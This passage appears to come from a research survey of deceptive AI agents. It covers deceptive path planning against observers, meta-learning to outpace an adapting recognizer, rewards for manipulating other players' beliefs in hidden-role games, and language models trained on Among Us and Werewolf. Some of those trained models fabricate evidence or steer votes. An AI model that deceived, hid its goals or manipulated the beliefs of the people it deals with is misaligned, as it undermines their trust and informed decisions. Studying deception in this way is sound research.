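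Lewis and Miller had expected the two better deceivers to beat the honest agent by a wider margin. They report no significance test for the capture rates. If the trials are independent, DEAM's lead of about ten points over the honest agent is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead of three points over the ambiguity model with a map could easily be. The same ranking held in the continuous environment, where the ambiguity model with a map cannot run.

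Lewis and Miller attribute the small advantage to deceptive actions that change the pirate's beliefs without usefully changing its route. Poor predictions of those beliefs are probably not the main reason, since the pirate uses a cost-based recognizer, which is close to what both agents assume.

Suppose the tracker in Paris tries to intercept the driver at the station. She starts 11 km away and he starts 10 km away, and they travel at the same speed, so he wins if he drives straight there. Instead, he takes an ambiguous road that adds 2 km and lowers the probability she assigns to the station from 0.9 to 0.6. With two possible destinations, this roughly doubles the entropy of her beliefs, from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so he does very well by the ambiguity model's measure. But the station is still her best guess, so she drives straight to it and arrives a kilometre ahead of him. Lewis and Miller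 found that deceptive actions near the end of a path often fail like this because the pirate is already confident of the real goal.

A deceptive action can also change the pirate's target without changing its route much. Suppose the tracker's road to the station runs past the opera. If the driver convinces her early on that he is going to the opera, she sets off along the same road she would take to the station. If she realises her mistake by the time she reaches the opera, she has lost no time, while he has taken a detour. To avoid this, the driver would need to know where she is, and neither DEAM nor the ambiguity model uses the pirate's position.

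### Changing a belief and changing an action

The pirate's choice of target depends only on which goal it considers most probable, so a large change in its beliefs may have no effect, while a tiny one can change its target. If the station's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the entropy hardly changes, but the pirate turns towards the opera. An agent that maximises entropy therefore has no particular reason to prefer a small change that redirects the pirate.

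Other observers act at different thresholds. A bank manager with a spare guard might post him at a door that she considers only 20% likely to be the robbers' target. Robbers who kept that door's probability just below 50% would gain nothing against her. The last deceptive point therefore measures success well only if the observer acts on her best guess.

In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it. Information that would not change the decision has no value, however much it changes the person's beliefs. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, build this idea into the planner's objective. Their observer can block the agent's routes, and they score deception by the intervention that the observer's belief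 leads to. They argue that methods designed for passive observers do not apply here.

An agent that plans this way needs a fuller model of its observer, because it has to predict what she will conclude, what she will do about it and what she is able to do. Each extra prediction can be wrong. A driver who correctly judges that the tracker suspects the destination is the opera, but wrongly assumes that she is alone, may meet her colleague at the station.

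### People who expect to be deceived

A naive recognizer assumes that an agent heading for the station probably wants to go there, whereas a suspicious person may conclude the opposite. Suppose the tracker thinks it 60% likely that the driver is feigning, and that a feigning driver would head for the wrong one of two equally likely destinations. If she sees him drive towards the station, she should put the probability of the opera at 0.6. Simulation then works against the driver, because pretending to head for the opera makes her think the station more likely. Ambiguity is attractive against a wary observer mainly because, on a road that suits both destinations equally well, her estimate stays at 0.5 however suspicious she is.

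Liu and colleagues tested their agents on such observers. They knew of only one suitable recognizer that allows for deception, by Masters and Sardina, but they had based their own irrationality model on it, so its scores would not have been independent. Instead, they recruited 69 people online and told them that the agent might try to hide its destination. The participants saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a path and estimated how likely each destination was. An honest agent, the ambiguity model and two versions of the irrationality model each produced paths on 40 maps, which gave 480 partial paths. Each participant judged 38 of them, so each partial path received only five or six judgements on average.

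At 25% of the path, participants' accuracy was close to random, about one in three on maps with three destinations and one in five on maps with five. The real destination became clearer at 50% and 75%, but overall the participants were less accurate than the naive recognizer, even when the agent was honest. The deceptive agents hid their goals better on the maps with five destinations, where they had more false goals to use. On maps with three destinations, the ambiguity model had no visible advantage over the honest agent at 75% of the path. Participants identified its goal slightly more often than the honest agent's, but the difference was under 3%, and Liu and colleagues attributed it mostly to noise.

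Even the honest agent misled people early on. On average, the participants gave some false destination a higher probability than the real one, which the naive recognizer never did with an honest agent. Liu and colleagues presume that the participants suspected a trick and so discounted the obvious destination, in which case the warning led them to misread honest behaviour.

Uncertainty alone could produce the same result, because the simulation score subtracts the real destination's probability from that of the most likely false one. A participant who put all her probability on one of three destinations at random would score +1 two times out of three and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.33. With five destinations, the average would be +0.6. Accuracy at 25% was close to random, so participants could have scored above zero at that stage without suspecting deception. To separate the two explanations,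 the experiment would have needed a second group who had not heard that the agent might deceive them.

The same problem affects the finding that, at 75% of the path, the deceptive agents still deceived people but no longer deceived the naive recognizer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people take longer than the program to work out where a path leads. An observer who is slow to recognise efficient routes is easier to deceive than the model assumes, so a mismatch between the real and modelled observer can also help the agent. However, the participants had little reason to try hard because they received a flat four dollars, and they spent 11.5 minutes on average, whereas a convoy's enemies would study the map for longer.

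### A recognizer that learns from every trip

Someone who hides the destination of one journey may have to make a similar journey the next week. Cao and colleagues call this problem *repeated deceptive path planning*. Each journey is an episode, which runs as follows:

1. The agent travels to its real goal.
2. The observer sees the first part of the path and assigns a probability to every candidate goal.
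3. After the journey, the agent learns what these probabilities were.
4. The observer learns the real goal, sees the whole path and updates its recognizer.

The recognizer is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. It reads the agent's coordinates and produces a score for each goal. Cao and colleagues first trained it on shortest paths from the same maps, so it begins as an observer who expects efficient, honest travel. After every episode it takes one training step to reduce the loss

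$$\mathcal{L}_O(\phi) = -\log P(G^* \mid \tau; \phi),$$

where $G^*$ is the real goal, $\tau$ is the path and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss is high when the network gave the real goal a low probability, so an episode in which the agent fooled it badly also gives it a strong correction.

A fixed way of deceiving therefore stops working against the LSTM. Suppose the Paris driver takes the same shared road to the station every week. A cost-based recognizer will be no closer to identifying his destination in the tenth week than in the first, because the road is still equally good for the station and the opera. The LSTM doesn't depend on how good a road is, so it can learn that cars on this road end up at the station, and the unusual route that protected the driver then reveals where he is going.

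This also limits Lewis and Miller's argument that moving equally towards two goals makes the goals indistinguishable to any observer. If the observer remembers past trips, the early part of the path must also be equally common on trips to both places. The driver could arrange this by sometimes taking the shared road to the opera, but a planner that treats each trip separately has no reason to do so.

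### Why a reactive agent falls behind

An obvious remedy is to let the agent learn too. Cao and colleagues' *naive agent* adds the observer's last prediction to its reward and adjusts its policy after each episode. Both sides update once per trip, but the agent adjusts to the recognizer that judged its last path, and that recognizer has changed by the next trip. If the driver learns on Monday that the tracker expected him to go to the station, he changes his route to suit Monday's tracker. But by Tuesday the tracker has studied Monday's whole route and knows where it ended. Cao and colleagues call this *adaptation lag* and argue that it accumulates over many episodes.

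In principle, the agent could treat the observer's knowledge as part of the state, as Ornik and Topcu did with the cops' suspicion. But an observer that is a neural network has far too many parameters for this, and the agent cannot see them.

Cao and colleagues' own method, *Deceptive Meta Planning* (DeMP), has two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent adjusts after each episode, as the naive agent does. Its return for episode $k$ is

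$$R^{(k)} = \sum_t r_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) + \left(1 - P(G^* \mid \zeta^{(k)}; \phi^{(k)})\right) r(G^*),$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward, $\zeta^{(k)}$ is the part of the path that the observer saw and $r(G^*)$ is the value of the real goal. If that value is 100, the agent earns a bonus of 20 when the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.8, and 80 when the observer gives it 0.2. This is a belief-induced reward, but the belief comes from the real observer's output instead of the agent's own calculation.

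The training loss also penalises predictions that are far from equal across the candidate goals, so it favours high entropy. The bonus and this penalty encourage slightly different predictions. With five goals, the bonus is highest when the real goal has a probability of zero, while the penalty is lowest when every goal has a probability of 0.2. DeMP therefore rewards both simulation and dissimulation, and a weight sets the balance between them.

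The upper level changes the policy from which these adjustments start. Let $\theta^{(0)}$ be the starting policy's parameters and $\theta^{(M)}$ the parameters after $M$ episodes of adjustment. The upper level tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\text{meta})}(\theta^{(0)}) = \mathcal{L}^{(M)}\left(\theta^{(M)}(\theta^{(0)})\right),$$

which is the loss the agent ends up with after adjusting $M$ times. In the main experiments $M$ is 2. After every two trips, DeMP shifts the starting policy slightly in a direction that should make the next two adjustments more successful, and the agent begins again from there. The idea comes from *meta-learning*, in which a program learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly to new tasks. Here the task stays the same and the observer changes.

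### Does DeMP anticipate the observer?

Cao and colleagues argue that the upper level lets the agent anticipate what the observer will learn. Their proof takes the simplest case, $M = 1$. The starting policy affects the next loss in two ways:

$$\nabla_{\theta^{(0)}} \mathcal{L}^{(\text{meta})} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta^{(1)}}\frac{\partial \theta^{(1)}}{\partial \theta^{(0)}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi^{(1)}}\frac{\partial \phi^{(1)}}{\partial \theta^{(0)}}.$$

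The term with $\theta^{(1)}$ covers the agent's own adjustment. The term with $\phi^{(1)}$ covers the observer's adjustment, since the observer trains next on the path the agent takes today. An agent that followed both terms would choose paths partly for how they would change the observer. For example, the driver might avoid a road that would fool the tracker today if she could also learn from it how to catch him tomorrow.

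The algorithm does not seem to use this second effect. Cao and colleagues' update rule contains only the term for the agent's own adjustments. Computing the observer's term requires knowing how a change in the agent's path alters the observer's parameters, but the agent receives only predictions. The implementation also ignores the second-order derivatives that link the final policy to the starting one. Consistent with this, DeMP performed about as well as the naive agent with $M = 1$, the case used in the proof.

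DeMP may work simply because it keeps changing its route. In Cao and colleagues' plots, the naive agent's paths stay bunched together over 400 episodes, while DeMP's spread into new clusters. An observer that takes one small training step per trip, using only the latest path, may never catch up with these changes. An observer that kept all the earlier paths might do better.

### How long the deception lasts

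Cao and colleagues compared DeMP with the naive agent, an honest agent, the ambiguity model and DEAM. They used grids of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares with large obstacles and five candidate goals. They ran each experiment 100 times with different random seeds, for 400 episodes per run. In each episode, the observer saw 40% to 60% of the path before making its prediction.

The paper plots the results as curves and gives no values in the text. The ambiguity model started well, because the observer had trained only on honest paths, but lost its advantage as the observer became familiar with its route. The probability of the real goal rose steadily for all the agents except DeMP, for which it was lowest throughout. By the last episode, the observer recognised the other agents' goals early in the path, while DeMP kept its goal's probability low for most of its path. DeMP's paths were slightly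 longer than the others'.

In a further test, the agents met a pirate who headed for whichever goal the observer rated most probable. Cao and colleagues took agents and observers that had already interacted for 50, 200 or 400 episodes and ran 100 trials for each combination. DeMP agents were captured least often at every stage. DeMP slowed the rise in captures as the observer gained experience, but didn't stop it.

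The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the agents were initialised, which makes the curves harder to interpret. According to the description of the method, DeMP first learns to imitate about 10,000 paths from the ambiguity model, and the naive agent starts from the same initialisation. According to the discussion of the results, both start from "the same honest initialization". The comparison between DeMP and the naive agent is fair either way, but it is unclear whether DeMP learned to deceive from the observer's feedback or began with a deceptive policy and learned to vary it.

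It is also unclear how often the real goal changed. Cao and colleagues write that they choose it at random at the beginning of each episode, but also that they choose a pair of start and goal positions at the beginning of the experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, an observer could learn to name it without looking at the path.

The strongest assumption is that the agent receives the observer's full set of probabilities after every trip. A real convoy would rarely get this. It might find out that the enemy had laid an ambush at the opera, which would reveal her best guess but not whether she thought it 90% or 35% likely. If there was no ambush, the convoy could not tell whether it had deceived her or she had never been watching. DeMP's bonus depends on the exact probability, so the agent would have much less to learn from.

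The observer must also report its beliefs honestly. When Cao and colleagues argue that DeMP optimises the right thing, they assume that a lower stated probability for the real goal always means a lower actual belief in it. A tracker who knew that the driver could read her predictions might break this assumption by writing "opera" in her notes every week and waiting for him at the station.

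## Rewarding an agent for changing what others believe about it

DeMP's bonus depends on probabilities that a real observer would rarely reveal. This matters less in a simulated game, because the training program runs all the players and can read their predictions. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) used this access to reward an agent for misleading other players about which team it belongs to. They call the method *Bayesian belief manipulation*.

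### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues built a game called *Rescue the General*, inspired by party games such as Werewolf in which players hide their roles. In its main version, six soldiers move around a grid. Four are blue and must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One is red and must find and shoot the general. The last is a green lumberjack who earns a point for every tree he harvests and gains nothing from the general's rescue or death.

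Blue soldiers know which direction the general is in, but not which team anyone else is on. The red soldier does not know where the general is, but he can see the team of every soldier in view. Each soldier sees only five or six squares in any direction. Nobody can speak, so blue soldiers have to judge the others by how they move and whom they shoot. Red scores 10 if the general dies, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out. Even without a bonus, the red soldier has a reason to mislead blue, since a blue soldier who recognises him can shoot him first.

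### Predicting what others predict

A blue soldier interprets another player's action based on what she thinks that player could see. Suppose red fires east, where the general is standing. If she thinks red has seen the general, the shot exposes red, but if she doesn't know the general is there, she may explain the shot differently. To predict her conclusion, red has to estimate what she thinks he has seen. This is second-order theory of mind, and Aitchison and colleagues stop there because earlier research found little benefit in going deeper.

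Each agent has two neural networks with separate weights. The *policy module* receives only what the soldier sees and chooses its actions. It has a separate output for each team, so it also gives what the soldier would have done on another team. The *deception module* predicts every other player's team and actions. It also makes *inverse predictions*, estimates of what each other player is predicting about the agent. The training program corrects the module by comparing these estimates with the other players' actual predictions.

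The deception module is therefore an explicit observer model. Unlike the observer model in the ambiguity model, it is trained to fit the particular observers in the game.

### The ratio and the bonus

For an agent $i$, an observer $j$ and an action $a$, the method calculates

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h_{i,j,i})}{\sum_{z} \pi_z(a \mid h_{i,j,i})\, P_{i,j}(z)}.$$

Here $h_{i,j,i}$ is the agent's estimate of what the observer thinks the agent has seen. The term $\pi_z(a \mid h_{i,j,i})$ is the probability that a player on team $z$ would take action $a$ after seeing that, and the star marks the agent's real team. $P_{i,j}(z)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability the observer currently assigns to the agent being on team $z$. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies her old probability for the real team by $\rho$ to get the new one.

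Suppose a blue soldier has only counted the other five players, so she gives red a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. Red is considering firing at a nearby soldier, which a red player would do with probability 0.6, a green player with 0.1 and a blue player with 0.2. Then

$$\rho = \frac{0.6}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.6}{0.26} = 2.31,$$

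and her probability that he is red rises to 0.46. If he walks up to a tree instead, the three probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. In that case $\rho$ is 0.42 and her probability falls to 0.08.

The bonus is $-\log \rho$, so red loses 0.84 for firing and gains 0.88 for walking to the tree. An action that all teams are equally likely to take has a $\rho$ of 1 and earns nothing. The same is true of any action in front of an observer who is already certain of red's team, so red gains no bonus by continuing to pretend.

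Since each new probability is the old one times $\rho$, the bonuses from one observer add up to the logarithm of her first probability minus the logarithm of her last. If red walks to the tree and then does something that brings her estimate back to 0.2, he loses the 0.88 he gained. Without discounting, the total would depend only on her final belief, but discounting makes it slightly better to deceive early. The sums will not match exactly in practice because a network supplies the probabilities.

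Aitchison and colleagues add up the bonuses for all living observers, but include only a random tenth of those out of sight because their contribution is noisy. The agent's reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{int}},$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the game's own reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the rescaled bonus and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In early tests with $\alpha$ at 0.5, agents got about a quarter of their reward from the bonus. The researchers kept it small so that red would still try to win.

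### What the bonus changed

The experiment had two groups of four training runs, each lasting 300 million interactions. In one group, only red received the bonus, with $\alpha$ at 0.5. In the other, $\alpha$ was 0 for all agents.

At the end of training, blue players gave each player's true team an average probability of 0.617 if they had trained against red agents with the bonus, and 0.707 if they had not. The 95% confidence intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Aitchison and colleagues give 0.659 as the score of a blue player who relies only on counting players, and conclude that the deceptive red agents left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing.

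That conclusion is doubtful because the figure of 0.659 lies inside the interval around 0.617, and the paper does not derive that figure. A blue soldier who is certain of his own team and gives every other player probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would score 0.45 on the geometric average that the paper uses, or 0.53 on an ordinary average. The training games sometimes began with a player missing, which makes the baseline harder to calculate. But if the true baseline is close to these values, blue still learned something from watching.

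Red's score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. If every game ended in a rescue or a killing, red's share of wins rose from about 6% to 14%. The improvement appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive agents, but eventually reached the same level.

One possible reason for the small gain is that blue does not act on the beliefs that red manipulates. Blue's estimates of the other players' teams come from its deception module. Its policy module picks actions from its own observations and has to develop any suspicion of red independently, so misleading the deception module may not mislead the policy module. If an observer's belief is whatever best predicts its actions, the fall from 0.707 to 0.617 is only indirect evidence that blue held false beliefs.

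### After the belief predictor is gone

Aitchison and colleagues discard the deception module when training ends, so the finished red agent chooses its actions from its own observations alone. It still plays deceptively because training adjusted its policy towards actions that the module had scored as misleading. An observer model used only in training can therefore have a lasting effect on the policy, and red's policy remains suited to the observers it trained with.

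The Bayesian calculation is part of the training reward, and the agent does not repeat it when it plays. Starace and colleagues instead describe an agent that uses Bayesian inference to predict how each possible action would change the other team's beliefs, then selects one that hides its allegiance. Such an agent would be a planner like the ones for the Paris driver.

Deleting the deception module would therefore not make red honest, and the finished agent has no separate component that predicts blue's beliefs. The policy module might use its memory to track something similar, but the experiment did not test for this.

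### What the experiment says about incentives

Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive, even though they too had a deception module. The training program multiplied the module's bonus by zero for these agents, and the policy module could not read the deception module's predictions, so the observer model could not influence what the agents did. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the incentive and does not show whether having an observer model leads to deception. Testing that would require another group whose policy receives the inverse predictions as an input, without any bonus for using them.

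Red did not learn to deceive from the game's own reward, and the reason is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may benefit red less than they expected, or that a deceptive strategy that also wins may be hard to learn.

Green became deceptive even without a bonus. It began honestly, but its actions increasingly misled others about its team as training went on. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pretend to be green, so green had to pretend to be something else to avoid being shot by blue. This explanation best fits the runs in which red received the bonus, since red did not learn to deceive without it. If the explanation is right, rewarding red for deception gave green a reason to deceive.

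### Hiding information without predicting anyone

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, had already trained agents to hide their goals without a predictor of the observer. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two goals is worth reaching, and a second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone to maximise

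$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S),$$

where $I$ is the *mutual information* between her action $A$ and her goal $G$, given her state $S$. It measures how much her next action reveals about her goal to someone who knows where she is. If $\beta$ is positive she earns a reward for revealing the goal, and if it is negative she pays a penalty.

To calculate $I$, the training program compares Alice's policy for her current goal, $\pi_g$, with the average of her policies for all goals, $\pi_0$:

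$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi_g(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_g(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right].$$

Suppose the Paris driver goes to the station and the opera equally often. If he turns left at a fork on 90% of trips to the station and 10% of trips to the opera, his turn carries 0.53 bits of information about his destination. If he turns left equally often on both kinds of trip, it carries none.

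The fraction inside the logarithm is $\rho$ for an idealised observer who sees what Alice sees and gives each goal its original probability. When $\beta$ is negative, Alice therefore receives $|\beta|$ times the average $-\log \rho$ bonus for that observer.

This average can never be positive. Suppose red can only fire at the soldier or walk away, and that red, green and blue players would walk away with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. Walking away earns red 0.62, but he fires 60% of the time and loses 0.84 each time, so his average is −0.26. If an observer knows every team's policy and sees everything he sees, he can at best earn zero, by matching the average behaviour she expects. To earn more over many games, he needs observers who misjudge what he has seen or whose knowledge of his policy is out of date.

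Strouse and colleagues include the information penalty in the reward at every step, so Alice learns to avoid states in which she would later have to give herself away. Aitchison and colleagues also put deception into the reward, which lets the agent take later opportunities to deceive into account, although they present this as what sets their method apart. A clearer difference is that the information penalty can only reward dissimulation, since Alice gains nothing extra if Bob goes to the wrong goal.

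The penalty is well suited to an observer who learns from past trips, because it makes Alice's early moves similar whatever her goal. Strouse and colleagues tested this by freezing each Alice and training Bobs to follow her. On a small grid with goals in the top corners, Alice learned to hide her goal by walking straight up for as long as she could, which did not lengthen her route. They trained ten Bobs with each Alice and reported results only for the best one. Even so, Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than with an Alice trained to reveal it.

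In a second game, Alice can pick up a key for the right door or take a longer route to a master key that opens both. Without the penalty, Alice never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her in almost every episode. With the penalty, she learned to take the longer route in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time. She had trained without Bob, and the longer route made her solo results worse.

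### Letting the task decide what others should believe

Both methods fix in advance how the agent should try to influence beliefs. Bayesian belief manipulation rewards red equally whether a blue soldier takes him for blue or for green, even though being taken for green helps him little if blue shoots lumberjacks. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (D-BOS; Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), the agent instead learns from the game's reward how to influence beliefs. D-BOS trains a *belief critic*, a network that estimates the agent's future reward from what the agent sees and what each observer believes about the agent's role.

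The program then uses Bayes' rule to predict the observers' beliefs $k$ steps ahead, and calculates how small changes to the policy would alter them. It adjusts the policy towards producing beliefs that the critic rates highly. These may be false beliefs among opponents and true ones among allies. The policy does not take the predicted beliefs as an input, so here too the observer model is used only during training.

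Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with Bayesian belief manipulation and with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on which they built both. They ran the comparison in Rescue the General and a version of Avalon, a game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. The table gives the agent's win rates with standard errors. In "separate views", D-BOS estimates each observer's perspective instead of using the agent's own observation for all of them.

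| Method | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, game reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead, separate views | not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 |

The paper concludes that a fixed, short-sighted incentive to deceive does harm, because it makes agents so cautious that observers notice. The win rates are weak evidence for this. In Avalon, Bayesian belief manipulation won 44%, 15% and 14% of games in its three runs, and its best run had a higher win rate than any PPO run. The paper also offers no direct evidence that observers noticed the caution. "Short-sighted" is only partly fair, since the method calculates each bonus one step at a time but the agent learns to maximise the total.

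The best evidence for D-BOS is that all three Avalon runs with separate views beat every PPO run. Looking further ahead is riskier because errors in the predicted beliefs accumulate. Sane and colleagues prove that the maximum error grows in proportion to $k$, which may be why looking five steps ahead did so badly in Rescue the General. They trained the opponents alongside the agent, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar players.

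D-BOS and PPO pursue the same game reward, so comparing them comes closer than the earlier experiment to testing how an observer model affects an agent that gets no bonus for deception. However, a higher win rate does not show that the agent misled anyone, because D-BOS can also win by helping allies recognise it.

### Measuring the listener instead of predicting her

Starace and colleagues rate the realism of Bayesian belief manipulation outside its game as close to zero, because it needs discrete actions, a stable group of players with identifiable roles, and observers who reason about the probabilities of those roles. This is a fair criticism of the formula for $\rho$, but a designer can reward changes in belief without the formula by asking the observers what they believe.

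In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a text version of Among Us, in which innocent crewmates try to identify an imposter. Between messages, the program prompts every living crewmate for a vote and adds up the probabilities they give to the true imposter. A crewmate's reward for speaking is the change in this total. If three listeners go from 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker's reward is 0.6. The sign is reversed for an imposter, so the same message would give it a reward of −0.6. The trained imposters learned to accuse other players, sometimes successfully.

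Votes are even easier to measure. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a player on the werewolf's side when others voted for an innocent player of its choice. Its success rate at this rose by 2.1% to 28.7% over training, depending on the language model. Rewarding models only for winning worked much less reliably. In one such run on Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. Like the red agents without a bonus, these models had a reason to mislead when they played the werewolf's side, but the result of a game gave them little information about which of their actions had helped.

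A reward for producing true beliefs does not guarantee honesty either. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the real imposter. If Green is the imposter, a crewmate who falsely claims to have seen Green leave the room where the body was gives listeners a false belief about what happened. The crewmate can still be rewarded, because the reward depends only on whether listeners move towards believing that Green is the imposter.

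A more detailed measure could count both. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) defines *belief misalignment* as how much further from the truth a speaker moves a listener's beliefs, summed over a list of facts and divided by the number of messages. Suppose two statements are true and the listener gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total error of 1. If two messages change these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the total error rises by 0.2 to 1.2, so the misalignment is 0.1. A penalty on this quantity would discourage the crewmate's invented sighting only if the designer had included it in the list, and only if it increased the total error more than the correct accusation reduced it.

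## Deceiving by reasoning one level deeper than the target

An agent can learn or plan to deceive even if its reward includes no bonus for changing an observer's beliefs. If it can predict what the observer will conclude and do, it can work out when a false belief would raise its ordinary reward. Researchers have studied this with *interactive POMDPs*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005.

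A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a decision process in which the agent cannot see the state directly. It gives each possible state a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. An interactive POMDP adds other agents to the things it is uncertain about. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, describe each agent by a type

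$$\theta = \langle \psi, b \rangle,$$

where $\psi$ covers what the agent wants and can perceive, and $b$ is what it believes. An agent $\mu$ then holds beliefs about pairs

$$is_{\mu_k} = \langle s, \theta_{\nu_{k-1}} \rangle$$

of a state $s$ and the type of another agent, $\nu$. Since $\nu$'s type includes its beliefs, which may be about $\mu$, this could go on forever. The number $k$ prevents that, because an agent at level $k$ assumes that the others reason at level $k-1$.

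This number is the agent's *depth of mentalizing*. An agent at level −1 has no model of other agents and treats them as part of its surroundings. A level-0 agent assumes others are at level −1 and infers what they want from what they do. A level-1 agent assumes it faces a level-0 agent, so it can predict what that agent will infer. In the Paris example, a tracker who takes the driver's route at face value is at level 0, a driver who picks a route to mislead her is at level 1, and a tracker who recognizes the deception is at level 2.

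### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues tested these agents in a repeated ultimatum game. On each of 12 trials, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The level-0 receiver believes it faces one of three level −1 senders. One makes offers at random. The other two try to keep as much as they can and profit only from what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. A threshold sender usually opens close to zero and raises its offer after a refusal. Once the receiver accepts or the sender reaches its limit, the sender repeats its last offer until the game ends.

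The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's low offers until the sender will go no higher, because refusing pushes later offers up. It should accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't improve later ones.

It identifies the sender mainly from the early offers. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the three types. A random sender makes each of the 11 offers 9% of the time. If threshold senders choose as noisily as the paper's receiver does, they open with zero about 63% of the time and with half the money only 0.4% of the time. An opening offer of zero lowers the probability of a random sender from 0.33 to 0.07, while an offer of half raises it to 0.91.

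The level-1 sender also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, but it can simulate this inference. It opens with a fairly high offer, which leads the receiver to infer that the sender's offers are random, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver accepts the low offers because it expects that refusing would not help. These offers do not correct its belief, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other, whereas a threshold sender would have repeated the offer the receiver had just accepted.

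Throughout the 12 trials, the receiver thought the sender was most likely random. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. A random sender keeps half on average, so if the receiver expected this, the deceptive senders kept about 0.70 and 0.85 per trial and left the receiver 0.30 and 0.15.

This trick works because the receiver considers the possibility that the sender is random, which fits every possible offer and makes resistance pointless. A receiver that did not consider this possibility would need another explanation for the high opening offer, and might go on bargaining. The sender also has an exact model of how the receiver reasons and how noisy its choices are. The same plan would earn less against a receiver that sometimes refused low offers out of irritation.

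### Feigned preferences and a sceptical seller

Shoppers do something similar when they hide their interest in an item to keep its price down. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models this with a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, and loses utility equal to the distance walked. The seller watches, then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer purchases one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

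Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and worth 1 to the buyer, while the orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. A level −1 buyer takes the orange, for a gain of 1. A level-0 seller infers that anyone who walks that far for an orange must value it at more than 8, so he prices it at just under 8. The buyer purchases it and gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2.

A level-1 buyer anticipates this price. She takes the apple at a loss of 1, and the seller concludes only that the apple is worth more than 2 to her. If he then charges 5.5 for the apple and 4.5 for the orange, she buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 3.5. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, level-1 buyers always took a fruit that was very close, however little they liked it. They also misled the seller in subtler ways. When the apple was 7 steps away, a naive buyer would choose it if it was worth more than 7 to her, but a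 level-1 buyer preferred it only if it was worth more than about 7.5. A level-1 buyer who valued the apple at 7.2 would therefore usually take the orange and could buy the apple for less later.

The level-2 seller knows about these tricks. When a buyer takes a fruit that is very close, he learns nothing about her preference, because a level-1 buyer would take it whichever fruit she preferred, so he charges the same for both. When she walks to the more distant fruit, he treats this as strong evidence that she likes it. He is sceptical in that some of the buyer's actions change his beliefs less than they would change a naive seller's, and others do not change them at all.

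In the example, the sceptical seller charges 5 for each fruit, and the buyer who took the apple ends up with 3 instead of 3.5. This is still better than taking the orange and revealing how much she wants it. Because the seller is sceptical, she can no longer make him believe that she prefers apples, but she can still hide what she prefers. In the terms used for the convoy, the first is simulation and the second is dissimulation.

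A level-3 buyer who knows that the seller is sceptical must therefore behave much like a level-1 buyer, because otherwise the seller would charge too much for her favourite fruit. She can attempt only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

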